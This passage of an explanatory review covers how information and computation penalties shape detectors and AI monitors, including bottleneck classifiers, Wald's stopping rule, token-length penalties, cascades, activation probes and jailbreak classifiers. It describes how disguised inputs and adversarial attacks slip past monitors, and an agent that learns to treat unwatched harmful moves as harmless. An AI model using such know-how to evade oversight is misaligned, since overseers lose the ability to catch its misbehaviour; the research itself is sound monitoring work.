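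The paper also describes GRPO inconsistently. In one place it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. In the training algorithm it instead subtracts a second network's prediction, which would also remove a constant penalty because the network would learn to predict it. Elsewhere it divides each advantage by the group's average advantage plus 0.1. It first describes the group as the set of predictions within one thread, and later as 32 agents that train at the same time.

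The paper's description of the training suggests that the detector was trained on the reward without the charge. The code that produced the results would show which reward the detector learned from, and the paper names a public repository for its code.

### What the results show

The paper's main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are bad) and recall. *Hide-and-Shill* reports an F1 of 0.90, with precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.91. The best baseline, a DeepSeek model fine-tuned to classify text as manipulation or not, scores 0.73. A network that models user interactions scores 0.70, an older kind of text classifier 0.69, and a set of hand-written rules 0.58.

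The comparison is uneven because the detector uses price data and none of these baselines do. Surges in price and volume helped to define the labels, so some of the detector's lead may come from learning the labelling rule. When the researchers removed the price data and the raw text, leaving only the features that a language model had extracted, the detector's F1 fell to 0.78, which eliminated about 70% of its lead over the best baseline.

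Another test used 1,000 disguised posts, which avoid slang such as "moon" and use phrases like "value appreciation" instead. The detector missed 10.8% of them, while the fine-tuned DeepSeek model missed 31.1%. But all 1,000 posts were manipulative, so a detector that flagged everything would have missed none. DeepSeek-32B wrote the posts and also plays the shiller in training, so the detector might miss more posts that people disguise in other ways.

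The researchers also ran ablations, which remove or disable one part of a system to see what it contributes. Freezing the top three layers of Llama 3 reduced F1 from 0.88 to 0.73. Removing the module that models how manipulation affects prices raised the share of missed disguised posts to 27.4%. Other ablations removed inputs or replaced GRPO with older algorithms. None of the ablations changed the attention price. The paper names the rational inattention reward as one of two innovations behind the detector's ability to adapt, but none of its experiments support that claim.

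Several of the paper's figures also contradict each other. In one passage, GRPO needs 1,200 episodes to reach 90% of the maximum reward, compared with 2,800 and 4,100 for two other algorithms, PPO and TRPO. In a later passage, the figures are 182, 420 and 294, which reverses the order of PPO and TRPO. The algorithm for the version with language models stops after 1,000 episodes, short of the 1,200 in the first passage. The researchers report fine-tuning the shiller on 100,000 real cases of manipulation, but 8.7% of 100,000 threads is only 8,700. Elsewhere the paper attributes the 8.7% to a review of research on online fake news. These may be drafting errors, but they make it unwise to rely on the exact results.

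Two of the nine authors list their affiliation as Gradient Network, whose distributed computing design the paper adopts and recommends. That gives them a stake in the overall system, though not obviously in the attention charge.

### Systems that come close

Other researchers have combined rational inattention with filtering, detection or training, but not with all three. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, 2022) models a filter for spam, phishing or misinformation together with the person who reads what it lets through. The reader, not the filter, bears the information cost, which is $\lambda$ times mutual information. The filter's accuracy is fixed, and the paper proves theorems about the game without training anything.

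A radar that decides whether a target is present is also a detector. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) assumes that an enemy's radar is rationally inattentive because more accurate sensing uses more resources. An observer watches how the radar responds and infers its penalties for delays and false alarms. This method doesn't require the radar to have been trained with a penalty for using those resources.

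*RADAMS* (2021) does use reinforcement learning, in a system that protects industrial equipment from intruders. The attackers set off large numbers of false alerts to exhaust the human operators, and the program learns how best to manage the operators' attention. Its model of attention draws on expertise, stress and other human factors. The program helps people deal with alerts that another system has raised, so it isn't the detector.

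The simulated manager that Mu and colleagues trained comes closest to such a detector, though it sets wages rather than flagging anyone. It is explicitly penalized for mutual information, and it has to judge workers whose ability and effort it can't see directly. Mu and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, which *Hide-and-Shill* did not. In their one-step setting, a positive penalty reduced the manager's profits and left the workers better off.

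### An experiment that would isolate the charge

The same comparison would work for a detector. Researchers could train the *Hide-and-Shill* detector on the same threads with $\lambda$ at zero and at several positive values, change nothing else, and repeat each run with different random seeds. *Hide-and-Shill* compares GRPO with other algorithms using averages over 30 runs each, so repeated training is evidently feasible.

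*Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind on a simpler text task. A program reads a document word by word and decides whether it is about hockey or medicine. A noisy compression step reduces each word to $R$ nats before the decision. At 2 nats per word, the error rate is indistinguishable from that of a program that sees uncompressed words. At 1 nat, the program needs 1.11 times as many words to reach a given error rate, and at half a nat it needs 1.40 times as many. The error rate has the same floor with and without compression, so compression does not cause the floor.

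This experiment limits information rather than penalizing its use, and nobody tries to fool the program. It also supports adding some randomness to a detector when information is scarce. At a quarter of a nat per word, the best deterministic compression in the comparison would need about 24% more words than the noisy one.

For *Hide-and-Shill*, each label would need its own attention penalty. A run with one penalty for the whole group would be a useful check, since it should perform like the run with no penalty. The researchers would also need a detector with no attention penalty but a stricter threshold, set so that it flags the same share of comments as the penalized detector. Otherwise, higher precision might mean only that the penalty made the detector flag fewer comments.

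The results should include the number of bits each detector uses, along with its recall and false-alarm rate on real posts and on disguises from a source other than DeepSeek-32B. If the detector trained with the information penalty catches more of the new disguises at the same flagging rate, the penalty has helped it generalize. If recall only falls as $\lambda$ rises, the penalty is of little use here, because it doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

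## What do information penalties do to other classifiers and agents?

None of the *Hide-and-Shill* experiments varied the weight $\lambda$ on the information penalty, but researchers have often varied it in image classifiers. Most of these classifiers use the variational bottleneck, which penalizes the information that a noisy internal summary keeps about the image. The weight $\lambda$ (β in many papers) is the number of nats about the label needed to offset the penalty on one nat about the image. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, a classifier does best to ignore the image, because a summary can't contain more information about the label than about the image.

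### Why a mild penalty can help

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network without the penalty misread 1.38% of the test digits. With the penalty at $\lambda = 0.001$, the error fell to 1.13%, or 25 fewer mistakes in 10,000. When $\lambda$ rose above about 0.01, the summary carried less than the $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits needed to tell ten digits apart, and the error rose sharply. The best results came when the summary carried roughly 10 to 100 bits.

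The pattern was similar on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Alemi and colleagues trained new layers on features from an existing network. With neither noise nor penalty, the new layers reached 78.75% accuracy. With noise but no penalty, they reached 78.87%, and the summary carried an estimated 10,000 bits or more. With the penalty set at $\lambda = 0.01$, they reached 80.12% with about 45 bits. The existing network's own final layer scored 80.4%, so the penalty mostly recovered accuracy that the new layers had lost.

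A simple case with an exact solution shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose the inputs and the target are normally distributed, and the input consists of independent features, each with some correlation $\rho$ with the target. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, start from the known solution, in which the best summary drops a feature entirely if $\lambda \ge \rho^2$. Otherwise it keeps

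$$\frac12 \ln \frac{\rho^2(1-\lambda)}{\lambda(1-\rho^2)} \text{ nats}$$

about that feature. As the price rises, the features with the weakest correlations go first.

In a small training set, many weak correlations arise by chance. With 1,000 examples, a feature unrelated to the target typically shows a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. A penalty weight just above 0.001 removes such a feature, while a feature with a real correlation of 0.3 is kept until the weight reaches 0.09. Between those two weights the penalty removes mostly noise, and above 0.09 it starts to remove evidence. Images aren't normally distributed, so these numbers don't transfer to real classifiers, but the mechanism plausibly does.

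### How accuracy collapses

Tavakoli and Bose also tested eight penalty weights from 0.005 to 0.5 on four image sets with ten classes each. They used 5,000 training images per set and ran each setting with ten random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy of ordinary bottleneck classifiers at five of the weights. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| λ | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Nats per CIFAR-10 image |
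|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 20.8 |
| 0.036 | 94.5% | 64.0% | 54.2% | 50.6% | 6.5 |
| 0.134 | 91.1% | 45.9% | 41.9% | 37.3% | 2.4 |
| 0.259 | 86.3% | 27.2% | 26.7% | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 67.7% | 19.5% | 10.3% | 13.0% | 0.0 |

At the highest penalty, the CIFAR-10 classifier does no better than chance, and the house-number classifier scores 19.5%, about what it would get by always naming the most common digit. As the penalty rises, accuracy falls last on the easiest task. The sweep shows almost no benefit from a mild penalty, but it included no run without a penalty, and its lowest penalty was already within the range where Alemi and colleagues got their best results.

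Some of this collapse follows from the objective itself. Tavakoli and Bose trained a second kind of classifier by first training a network without any penalty, freezing it, and then training a small noisy compressor on its output for each value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, this version still classified 29.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its prediction loss was 1.935 nats and its summary carried 0.73 nats, so its total penalized loss was about 2.30. The collapsed classifier used no information and had a prediction loss of 2.304, so its total was practically the same even though the two-stage classifier was right nearly three times as often.

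The rest is a failure of training. On house numbers at $\lambda = 0.259$, the ordinary classifier had a total loss of 2.15 and an accuracy of 27.2%, while the two-stage version had a loss of 1.97 and an accuracy of 62.9%. Training the whole network at once therefore missed a much better solution at the same $\lambda$, which supports the advice to train a monitor without the penalty first. The value of $\lambda$ at which collapse began also varied a lot between seeds, so a designer who trains only one monitor per value could easily misjudge where it starts.

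Averaged over all values of $\lambda$ and all image sets, the two-stage version scored 65.6% and the ordinary one 57.3%. The two-stage version was more accurate mainly because it kept using information from the images, not because it compressed that information better. When Tavakoli and Bose compared classifiers at equal information use instead of equal $\lambda$, the two kinds had nearly the same prediction loss below about 2.5 nats, and the ordinary kind did better above 3. The two-stage version could also use much less information without losing much accuracy. On house numbers, going from 14.2 nats to 6.1 reduced its accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

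Even smaller penalties harm performance in other systems. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) uses several penalties at once to predict a continuous quantity. It recommends a weight of at most 0.001 for one of them, because at 0.1 the predictions became worse than always guessing the average.

Calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, does not reveal a collapse. At the lowest information penalty, the ordinary classifiers' confidence was off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 9 to 11 for the two-stage ones. But a single classifier trained on all four image sets also looked well calibrated at $\lambda = 0.5$, where it had stopped using the images, because it gave every class a probability near 10% and was right about that often.

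### Attacks, noise and unfamiliar images

Early experiments suggested that a bottleneck also protects a classifier against adversarial examples, images that an attacker alters slightly to cause an error. Alemi and colleagues tried to make ImageNet classifiers label photographs as soccer balls. The attack always succeeded on the classifiers without a penalty, but on only 17 of 30 photographs at $\lambda = 0.01$. (The other 13 still got a wrong label, just not the one the attacker wanted.)

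Much of this protection probably wasn't real. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, including Alemi, repeated the digit experiments with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021). Under the weak attacks, the bottleneck classifiers scored above 10% even when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full brightness range. Such an attacker can turn any image solid gray, so no classifier should beat the 10% that guessing gives, and the attack must have been missing changes that existed. These attacks follow the slope of the loss, which was hard to do in the penalized networks. When the researchers restarted a stronger attack from many random points, accuracy fell to zero.

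On CIFAR-10, with a related penalty, the result was less clear. The strongest attacks reduced the unpenalized classifiers' accuracy to 0%. Some penalized classifiers kept up to 15.8%, but others with the same settings and a different seed did much worse. All of them scored above 90% on unaltered images.

Korshunova and colleagues also built a toy problem to test whether a bottleneck keeps only what matters. The sign of one feature always gives the correct label. A second, much smaller feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. One bit about the first feature is enough, so the best summary ignores the second. The trained bottleneck classifier used both, and an attacker could fool it by shifting the second feature. The researchers don't know why, though the approximate penalty or the training method may have been the cause. The result is a bad sign for monitors that rely on a bottleneck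 to discard irrelevant cues. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses a bottleneck to detect when a model that describes images makes things up, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses one to make a learned reward harder to exploit.

When the disturbance is random noise rather than an attack, the penalty's effect depends on where the noise enters. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) varied the penalty in networks whose units communicate by brief pulses. When noise disturbed the units, every increase in the penalty lowered accuracy, and accuracy fell more when the noise was stronger. The pattern was different when noise was added to the images.

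The most relevant case for monitors is the detector of AI-generated images in *EIB-Net* (Zhang, Ma and Cao, 2026). It picks the smoothest patch of an image, where generators tend to leave too little fine texture, and passes it through a bottleneck with $\lambda = 0.001$. The researchers trained it on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on eight generators. It averaged 83.5%, while an ordinary network that saw whole images averaged 75.1%. Most of that gap could come from choosing the patch, but Zhang and colleagues report that removing the bottleneck noticeably lowers performance on unfamiliar generators.

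### Agents

Adding an information penalty can't raise the best possible return for an agent that acts in a sequence of steps. It can only help by changing which policy training finds, or by producing a policy that copes better when conditions change. Published gains have come in both ways, and sometimes from compression itself.

In *InfoBot* (2019), Goyal and colleagues penalized an agent for how much its moves in a maze revealed about its goal. The agent learned default habits and consulted the goal only at places such as junctions. Agents explored new mazes better when the researchers turned this penalty into a bonus for visiting similar places.

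*Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* reports that its agents, which controlled simulated robots, did better than comparable agents when the test environment differed from the training one. Leibfried and Grau-Moya found that their mutual information agent could compete with standard methods on similar robots, and could improve on one that rewards randomness. The comparison with that last method is between two penalties with different baselines, so it doesn't show what happens without a penalty.

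Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine designed *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) for compression. Their agent is penalized only for information that its own model of the world failed to predict, so it can reduce the penalty by seeking out predictable situations. It can then act for a while without seeing anything. A monitor rarely has this option, because it can't steer scammers towards predictable behavior.

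### Mice that choose when to listen

An experimenter cannot set $\lambda$ for an animal but can change the reward for a correct detection. In an experiment by de Gee and colleagues, 88 mice listened to a cloud of random tones until a pattern of sweeping pitch emerged, after five seconds on average. A mouse got sugar water if it licked within the next three seconds, but had to wait 14 seconds if it licked too early. The reward alternated between 2 and 12 microliters. When the reward was larger, the mice caught more of the patterns and reacted faster, but they also raised more false alarms.

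The optimal inattentive detector does the same when only the penalty for misses increases. In the example with one bad item in 1,000 and $\lambda = 20$, doubling that penalty raises recall from 67% to 99.8% and the false-alarm rate from 1.3% to 1.9%.

In *Attention when you need*, Boominathan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse on this task with reinforcement learning. Every 120 milliseconds, it decides whether to lick and whether to use high or low attention at the next step. High attention gives a more reliable observation but carries a fixed penalty. The simulated mouse reproduced the direction of all three changes. Without a penalty for early licks, it licked on almost every trial, which real mice don't do.

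Its attention came in bursts. The pattern has a 2.4% chance of starting at each step. Suppose low attention reveals nothing, and high attention becomes worthwhile once the probability of a pattern reaches 20%. A mouse that is sure there is no pattern yet can ignore the sound for ten steps, or 1.2 seconds. It then listens until it is confident enough to lick or the probability drops back below 20%. A larger reward that lowered the threshold to 10% would halve the initial wait. If low attention also reveals something, the bursts become irregular.

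In *Rational inattention in mice*, Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022) studied how mice allocate visual precision. Seven mice saw two striped patterns and earned milkshake by choosing the more vertical one. In one condition, every correct choice earned the same amount. In a second, the amount rose as the chosen pattern became more vertical, and in a third it fell. The patterns and the rule stayed the same, so only the rewards could favor a change in which orientations the mice saw precisely. Grujic and colleagues conclude that the mice shifted their precision to earn more. They also conclude that the mice saw common orientations relatively imprecisely, the opposite of what would happen if mice simply devoted more precision to whatever they saw most often.

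A theory of dopamine makes a similar prediction for whole situations. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* (Mikhael, Lai and Gershman, 2021) proposes that the background level of dopamine tracks how much reward is available, and that animals become more precise when it is high. The Shannon cost gives this a simple form. Suppose an animal estimates a normally distributed quantity and loses $R$ times the squared error. Its best precision (one divided by the variance) after looking is $2R/\lambda$, unless it started with at least that much, in which case it shouldn't look.

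These studies support the general tradeoff, in which precision rises with the stakes, but they provide much less evidence about the form of the cost. The simulated mouse has a fixed computation cost per attentive step and only two levels of attention, so some of its on-off behavior was built in. It also matches the real mice only in direction. And because a mouse's costs come from its metabolism, the mouse results can't show which penalty a designer should choose or whether training will find the best response to it.

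### Other explanations for the gains

A bottleneck may help only because it discourages overfitting, which many methods that need less computation also do. On the handwritten digits, a penalty for overconfident predictions had an error of 1.17% in earlier work by Pereyra and colleagues, four more mistakes in 10,000 than the bottleneck, though its error was 1.36% when Alemi and colleagues ran it. Some benefits don't need the penalty. Alemi and colleagues' noisy digit classifiers resisted one attack surprisingly well with $\lambda$ close to zero, which they attribute to the shape of the network. An experiment on a detector should therefore include the noisy network with no penalty and a network with ordinary regularization, tuned just as carefully.

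The amounts of information are also estimates. The 45 bits on ImageNet come from the standard normal upper bound, and nothing pulls summaries towards that distribution when the penalty is zero. The drop from 10,000 bits to 45 may therefore exaggerate how much information the network discarded. The same penalty can also lead to different amounts of information use. At $\lambda = 0.005$, Tavakoli and Bose's two-stage classifiers used 13.6 nats on average and the ordinary ones used 19.0.

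The biggest gap between these experiments and monitoring is that the benchmarks contain no rare, high-stakes events. Accuracy counts every error equally. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitors for Google's language models, instead chooses thresholds using a weight of 5 for a miss, 2 for a false alarm on a harmless prompt that resembles an attack, and 50 for a false alarm on certain other harmless prompts. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that costly monitoring be evaluated by recall at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which can matter more than how well a detector ranks items overall.

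When positives are rare, a detector's flags are less reliable, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) concerns detecting a heart condition in data with 471 negative examples for every positive one. If a detector had 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 99% of its flags would be correct on balanced data, but only about 16% would be correct at that ratio.

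A collapse is also harder to notice when bad items are rare. On a balanced ten-class benchmark, a classifier that ignores its input has a prediction loss of 2.3 nats and an accuracy of 10%. If one item in 1,000 is bad, a detector that ignores its input has a prediction loss of 0.008 nats and an accuracy of 99.9%.

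## What happens when computation is charged instead?

A penalty on bits doesn't penalize computation, so a designer who wants to limit computation has to penalize it directly, measuring it in readings, network layers, tokens or money. The oldest solution comes from factory inspection, where testing the same number of parts from every batch wastes effort on batches that are plainly good or bad. In Wald's (1945) *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the inspector decides after each part whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another part.

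### Wald's stopping rule

Suppose the marketplace monitor can examine one clue at a time, such as a link or the age of the sender's account, at a price of $c$ points per clue. Each clue looks suspicious in 80% of scams and 20% of harmless messages, independently of the others. If the monitor examines $N$ clues, it should minimize

$$\mathbb{E}[\,cN + 5\cdot\text{miss} + 1\cdot\text{false alarm}\,],$$

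where "miss" and "false alarm" equal 1 when that error happens and 0 otherwise.

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan explain in *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection* that the best rule for a cost of this kind is to keep a running total of the evidence and stop when it leaves a fixed interval. The total is a sum of log-likelihood ratios, which compare how probable each clue is in a scam and in a harmless message. Here a suspicious clue multiplies the odds of a scam by four and an innocent one divides them by four, so the total depends only on the difference between the number of suspicious and innocent clues.

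When the monitor is charged 0.05 points per clue, it should flag a message once suspicious clues outnumber innocent ones by three, and pass it once innocent clues outnumber suspicious ones by two. For a message whose first clue is suspicious and whose next three are innocent, the probability of a scam starts at 10%, rises to 31%, then falls to 10%, 2.7% and 0.7%, at which point the monitor passes the message. If the first three clues had all been suspicious, the probability would have reached 88% and the monitor would have flagged the message.

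| Price per clue | Passes at | Flags at | Clues per message | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 97% | 3.6 | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 88% | 3.3 | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.10 | 2.7% | 88% | 1.8 | 75.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 2.7% | 64% | 1.5 | 76.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | never looks | never looks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that examined a fixed number of clues per message would need eight to match both error rates in the second row, compared with an average of 3.3. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

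Recall responds to stakes differently here than under an information charge. Adding a miss penalty $M$ to the approximation that Nguyen and colleagues use for small $c$ gives

$$\text{miss rate} \approx \frac{c\,(1-\pi)}{\pi M D},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate and $D$ is the average evidence one clue gives about a harmless message (0.83 nats here). Doubling $M$ halves the misses. Under the mutual information charge, doubling $M$ in the example with one bad item in 1,000 cut the miss rate from 33% to 0.2%, because $M$ entered through an exponential.

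A price per clue is also an information cost, but it differs from Shannon's mutual information. Morris and Strack (2019) show in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information* that in a two-state problem, the average cost of reaching any set of posteriors by sampling equals the expected change in the log-likelihood ratio. Two independent readings therefore cost twice as much as one, which is not true of mutual information.

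The rule can lead a monitor to spend little or no computation on the hardest items, which a designer may not expect. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) finds that, with a constant cost per unit of time, the best stopping time is short for very easy problems, longer for moderately hard ones and short again for very hard ones, where further thought gains too little to justify the time. The marketplace shows the same pattern at 0.05 points per clue. If clues are right 95% of the time, the best monitor examines 1.2 of them per message and catches 95% of scams. If they are right 80% of the time, it examines 3.3, and at 60% it examines none and therefore catches no scams.

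That monitor stops examining clues because its estimate of their reliability is accurately low. A monitor that kept the same bounds but wrongly assumed 80% reliability would examine 5.3 clues per message, catch 64% of scams and flag 19% of harmless messages. So charging for computation can lead a monitor to neglect disguised scams, while one that fails to detect the disguise uses more computation on them and still performs badly.

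### Learning when to stop

Wald's inspector knows in advance how reliable each test is. A neural network has to learn when further work is worthwhile. In Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, a method from 2016, a network can run the same layers over and over on one input. At each step it outputs a halting probability, and it stops once these probabilities add up to nearly one. Training minimizes

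$$\text{task loss} + \tau\,(N + R),$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $R$ is the probability left over for the last step and $\tau$ is the price. The bracket is the ponder cost. A step count changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and training reduces the cost through $R$ instead.

Early exits work on ordinary networks. The designer attaches a small classifier after, for example, the fourth and eighth of twelve layers, and trains all the classifiers together on a weighted sum of their losses. When the network is in use, an item leaves at the first classifier whose confidence passes a threshold. If 70% of items leave after layer four and the rest go through all twelve, the average is 6.4 layers. The threshold implicitly sets how much accuracy the designer will trade for less computation. Wald's theorem doesn't carry over to either method, because a deeper layer reworks the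 same input without adding new evidence, and high confidence at layer four can be wrong.

Wald's own test is now also used to decide when to stop sampling a language model's answers to the same question. A common way to raise accuracy is to sample 40 answers and take the most frequent. In *ConSol*, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) treat each answer as a vote and stop as soon as the test shows that the leading answer is really ahead of the runner-up. With OpenAI's o3-mini at medium or high reasoning effort, this used 85% fewer tokens than 40 samples on the AIME24 competition problems, with no change in accuracy. At low effort, where answers disagree more, it used 64% fewer tokens and accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, a gain of three problems out of 30 that could be luck. On difficult science questions, it used 86% fewer tokens and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.7%.

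Lee and colleagues also let the test stop on weak evidence when no answer is clearly leading, because the most frequent answer is then usually wrong. Gonçalves describes the same pattern of stopping early on hard problems. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where a wrong answer scores the same after 40 samples as after five. A monitor that stops for lack of agreement would do better to send the item elsewhere than to report the majority verdict. Most such rules can act only between samples, but *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) cuts off individual answers partway through.

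### Buying measurements

Sometimes the expense is in obtaining the evidence. A medical scan costs more than a blood test, and a background check on a seller costs more than reading one message. If measurement $k$ costs $c_k$, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{error penalty} + \sum_k c_k\,\mathbb{1}[\text{buy } k]\Big].$$

Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón (2012), in *Multi-Stage Classifier Design*, train a chain of classifiers for this problem and test it on datasets that include medical data and explosives detection. Each stage either gives a verdict or incurs a penalty to take the next measurement. They prove that the best classifier at each stage combines two ordinary ones, one biased towards positive verdicts and the other towards negative. The stage gives a verdict when the two agree and takes the next measurement when they disagree, so the pair acts as a version of Wald's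 two bounds learned from data.

A reinforcement learning agent can also choose when to take measurements, if looking is an action that reduces its reward. The simulated mouse that lost reward for each moment of high attention worked this way. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that may have to accept a penalty to see their own reward. The agent should maximize its true reward, including rewards it never sees, minus the penalties for looking. In one example, a move loses 10 points, but the agent sees this only if someone is watching. An agent that records unseen rewards as zero will learn to treat the move as harmless.

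The same mistake is easy to make with a marketplace monitor. Nobody checks most of the messages it passes, so most of its misses produce no complaint. If the training program scores every pass without a complaint as correct, the monitor learns that examining messages adds little reward. Some of the budget must be used to find out what happened to the passed messages.

### A price per token

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and each token takes computing time. The simplest penalty, in the form given by *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), is

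$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length. The paper reports that mixing correctness and length in this naive way often lowers accuracy.

One cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an easy question gets four correct answers of 1,000 tokens and four of 3,000. If the penalty per token, $\gamma$, is 0.0001, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If $\gamma$ is a hundred times smaller, the advantages are still +1 and −1. Whenever every answer in a group is correct, the push towards brevity is as strong as the push towards correctness in a group that is half right and half wrong, regardless of the $\gamma$ the designer chose. Length hardly matters on a question the model usually gets wrong.

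*ExpThink* (2026) varies the reward for correct but wordy answers to test how severe the penalty should be. When the reward was zero, the same as for a wrong answer, the model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 7.9% on AIME24 and 43.6% on the easier MATH-500, far below the model's level before this training. When the reward was 0.7, accuracy on most benchmarks was 2 to 7 points higher than at the researchers' preferred setting, but answers were over 50% longer. Even a penalty that works may therefore lower accuracy by a few points. Switching back to GRPO's usual scaling left accuracy about the same but made answers 1.6 to 1.8 times as long.

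Some output length is waste. *ATLAS* (2026) trains a model to reason about images, and removing the length penalty made its outputs 43.8% longer but no more accurate.

Many recent methods try to penalize length less on hard questions. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) scales the length penalty on a correct answer by $s^k$, where $s$ is the share of sampled answers to that question that are correct. With $k=1$, a question the model solves nine times in ten carries nine times the penalty of one it solves once in ten. Answers that reach the length limit before finishing get the full penalty, so the model can't gain by rambling. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a variant that bases the length allowance on the longest correct answer in the group. According to *APR* (2026), penalties on total length still apply equally to repetition and necessary steps, and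 may remove both.

Adjusting the computation penalty by solve rate is appealing for a monitor because training would barely penalize computation on disguised scams that the monitor usually misses. But the solve rate is known only in training, so the monitor has to judge from the text whether a new message is a hard case, and a good disguise makes a hard case look easy.

Extra reasoning can also fail to improve results enough to justify any charge for computation. *The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) changed only the reasoning effort of three language models that ranked 100 US stocks on each of 241 days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the top ten and bet against the bottom ten, with realistic trading costs deducted. Each model ranked the stocks using numerical data, news, or news with the company names removed, which gives nine comparisons between low reasoning effort and little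 or none. Six of the nine estimates favored reasoning, but none showed a reliable gain.

These comparisons couldn't have detected a small benefit. Chen and Wang set 0.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per day as the smallest gain worth having, but even the narrowest of their nine confidence intervals ran from about −4.3 to +4.4. The clearest result was that low reasoning reduced returns by 9 basis points per day, with an interval that excluded zero. This came from DeepSeek's model repeating the task three times on 48 chosen days with the names removed. Over the whole year, the estimate for the same condition was slightly positive. Returns also didn't rise steadily with reasoning effort, and maximum reasoning did no better than none. Running all the models cost only \$415 in total, so token prices were not the problem. Daily news may contain so little evidence about next week's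 prices that reasoning for longer doesn't help.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Companies that monitor AI systems mostly save computation in another way. In a cascade, a cheap check looks at every item and decides which ones an expensive check should see. If the cheap check costs $c_1$, the expensive one $c_2$, and a share $e$ of items goes on to the second stage, then

$$\text{average cost} = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

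When a flag requires both stages to agree, overall recall is the first stage's recall times the second stage's recall on the bad items that reach it. Likewise, the overall false alarm rate is the first stage's false alarm rate times the second stage's rate on the good items that reach it.

Suppose the careful marketplace monitor, with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, uses 20 units of computation per message. Put a one-unit check in front of it that sends on 95% of scams and 20% of harmless messages. The share of messages sent on, $e$, is then 27.5%, and average computation falls by about two-thirds, to 6.5 units per message. If the two stages err independently, recall falls to 90.25% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%. Before any charge for computation, the cascade earns 449 points per thousand messages and the careful monitor alone earns 466, so the cascade is better once the charge for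 a careful reading exceeds about 0.025 points.

Recall could be from 90% to 95%, depending on whether the two stages miss different scams or the same ones. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise it above 95%. Recall falls further in longer chains. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) calculates that ten stages with 95% recall each have an overall recall of about 60%, while a 52% false-alarm rate at each stage falls to 0.14% overall.

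Average computation hardly falls when the events being detected are rare. If one message in 1,000 is a scam, the first stage still sends on 20% of traffic, nearly all of it harmless, and the average message takes 5 units of computation.

A more flexible cascade uses two thresholds. The first stage passes messages that score as very safe, flags those that score as very dangerous, and sends the rest on for a careful reading. Suppose the reward deducts 0.05 points for each careful reading, and the errors in that reading don't depend on the first score. Expected loss is then lowest if the first stage passes a message when the probability of a scam is below 1.3%, flags it when the probability is above 76%, and otherwise sends it on. A designer who sets the thresholds by hand is therefore also choosing how heavily to penalize computation, perhaps without knowing it.

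Programs can also choose the stages and thresholds of a cascade. *Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models* (2018) built cascades of image classifiers this way, and cut computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 compared with the best single models of the time, with no loss of accuracy.

### Probes and two-stage classifiers

An activation probe is the least compute-intensive first stage for monitoring a language model. As the model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them, often just a weighted sum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that obtaining the activations takes no extra computation once the model is running, and combines probes with monitors that need more computation.

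*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a system in use. It describes classifiers from Anthropic that look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons despite its training. The table compares four versions. Paid testers looked for weaknesses, and a weakness counted as serious only if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

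| System | Computation (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
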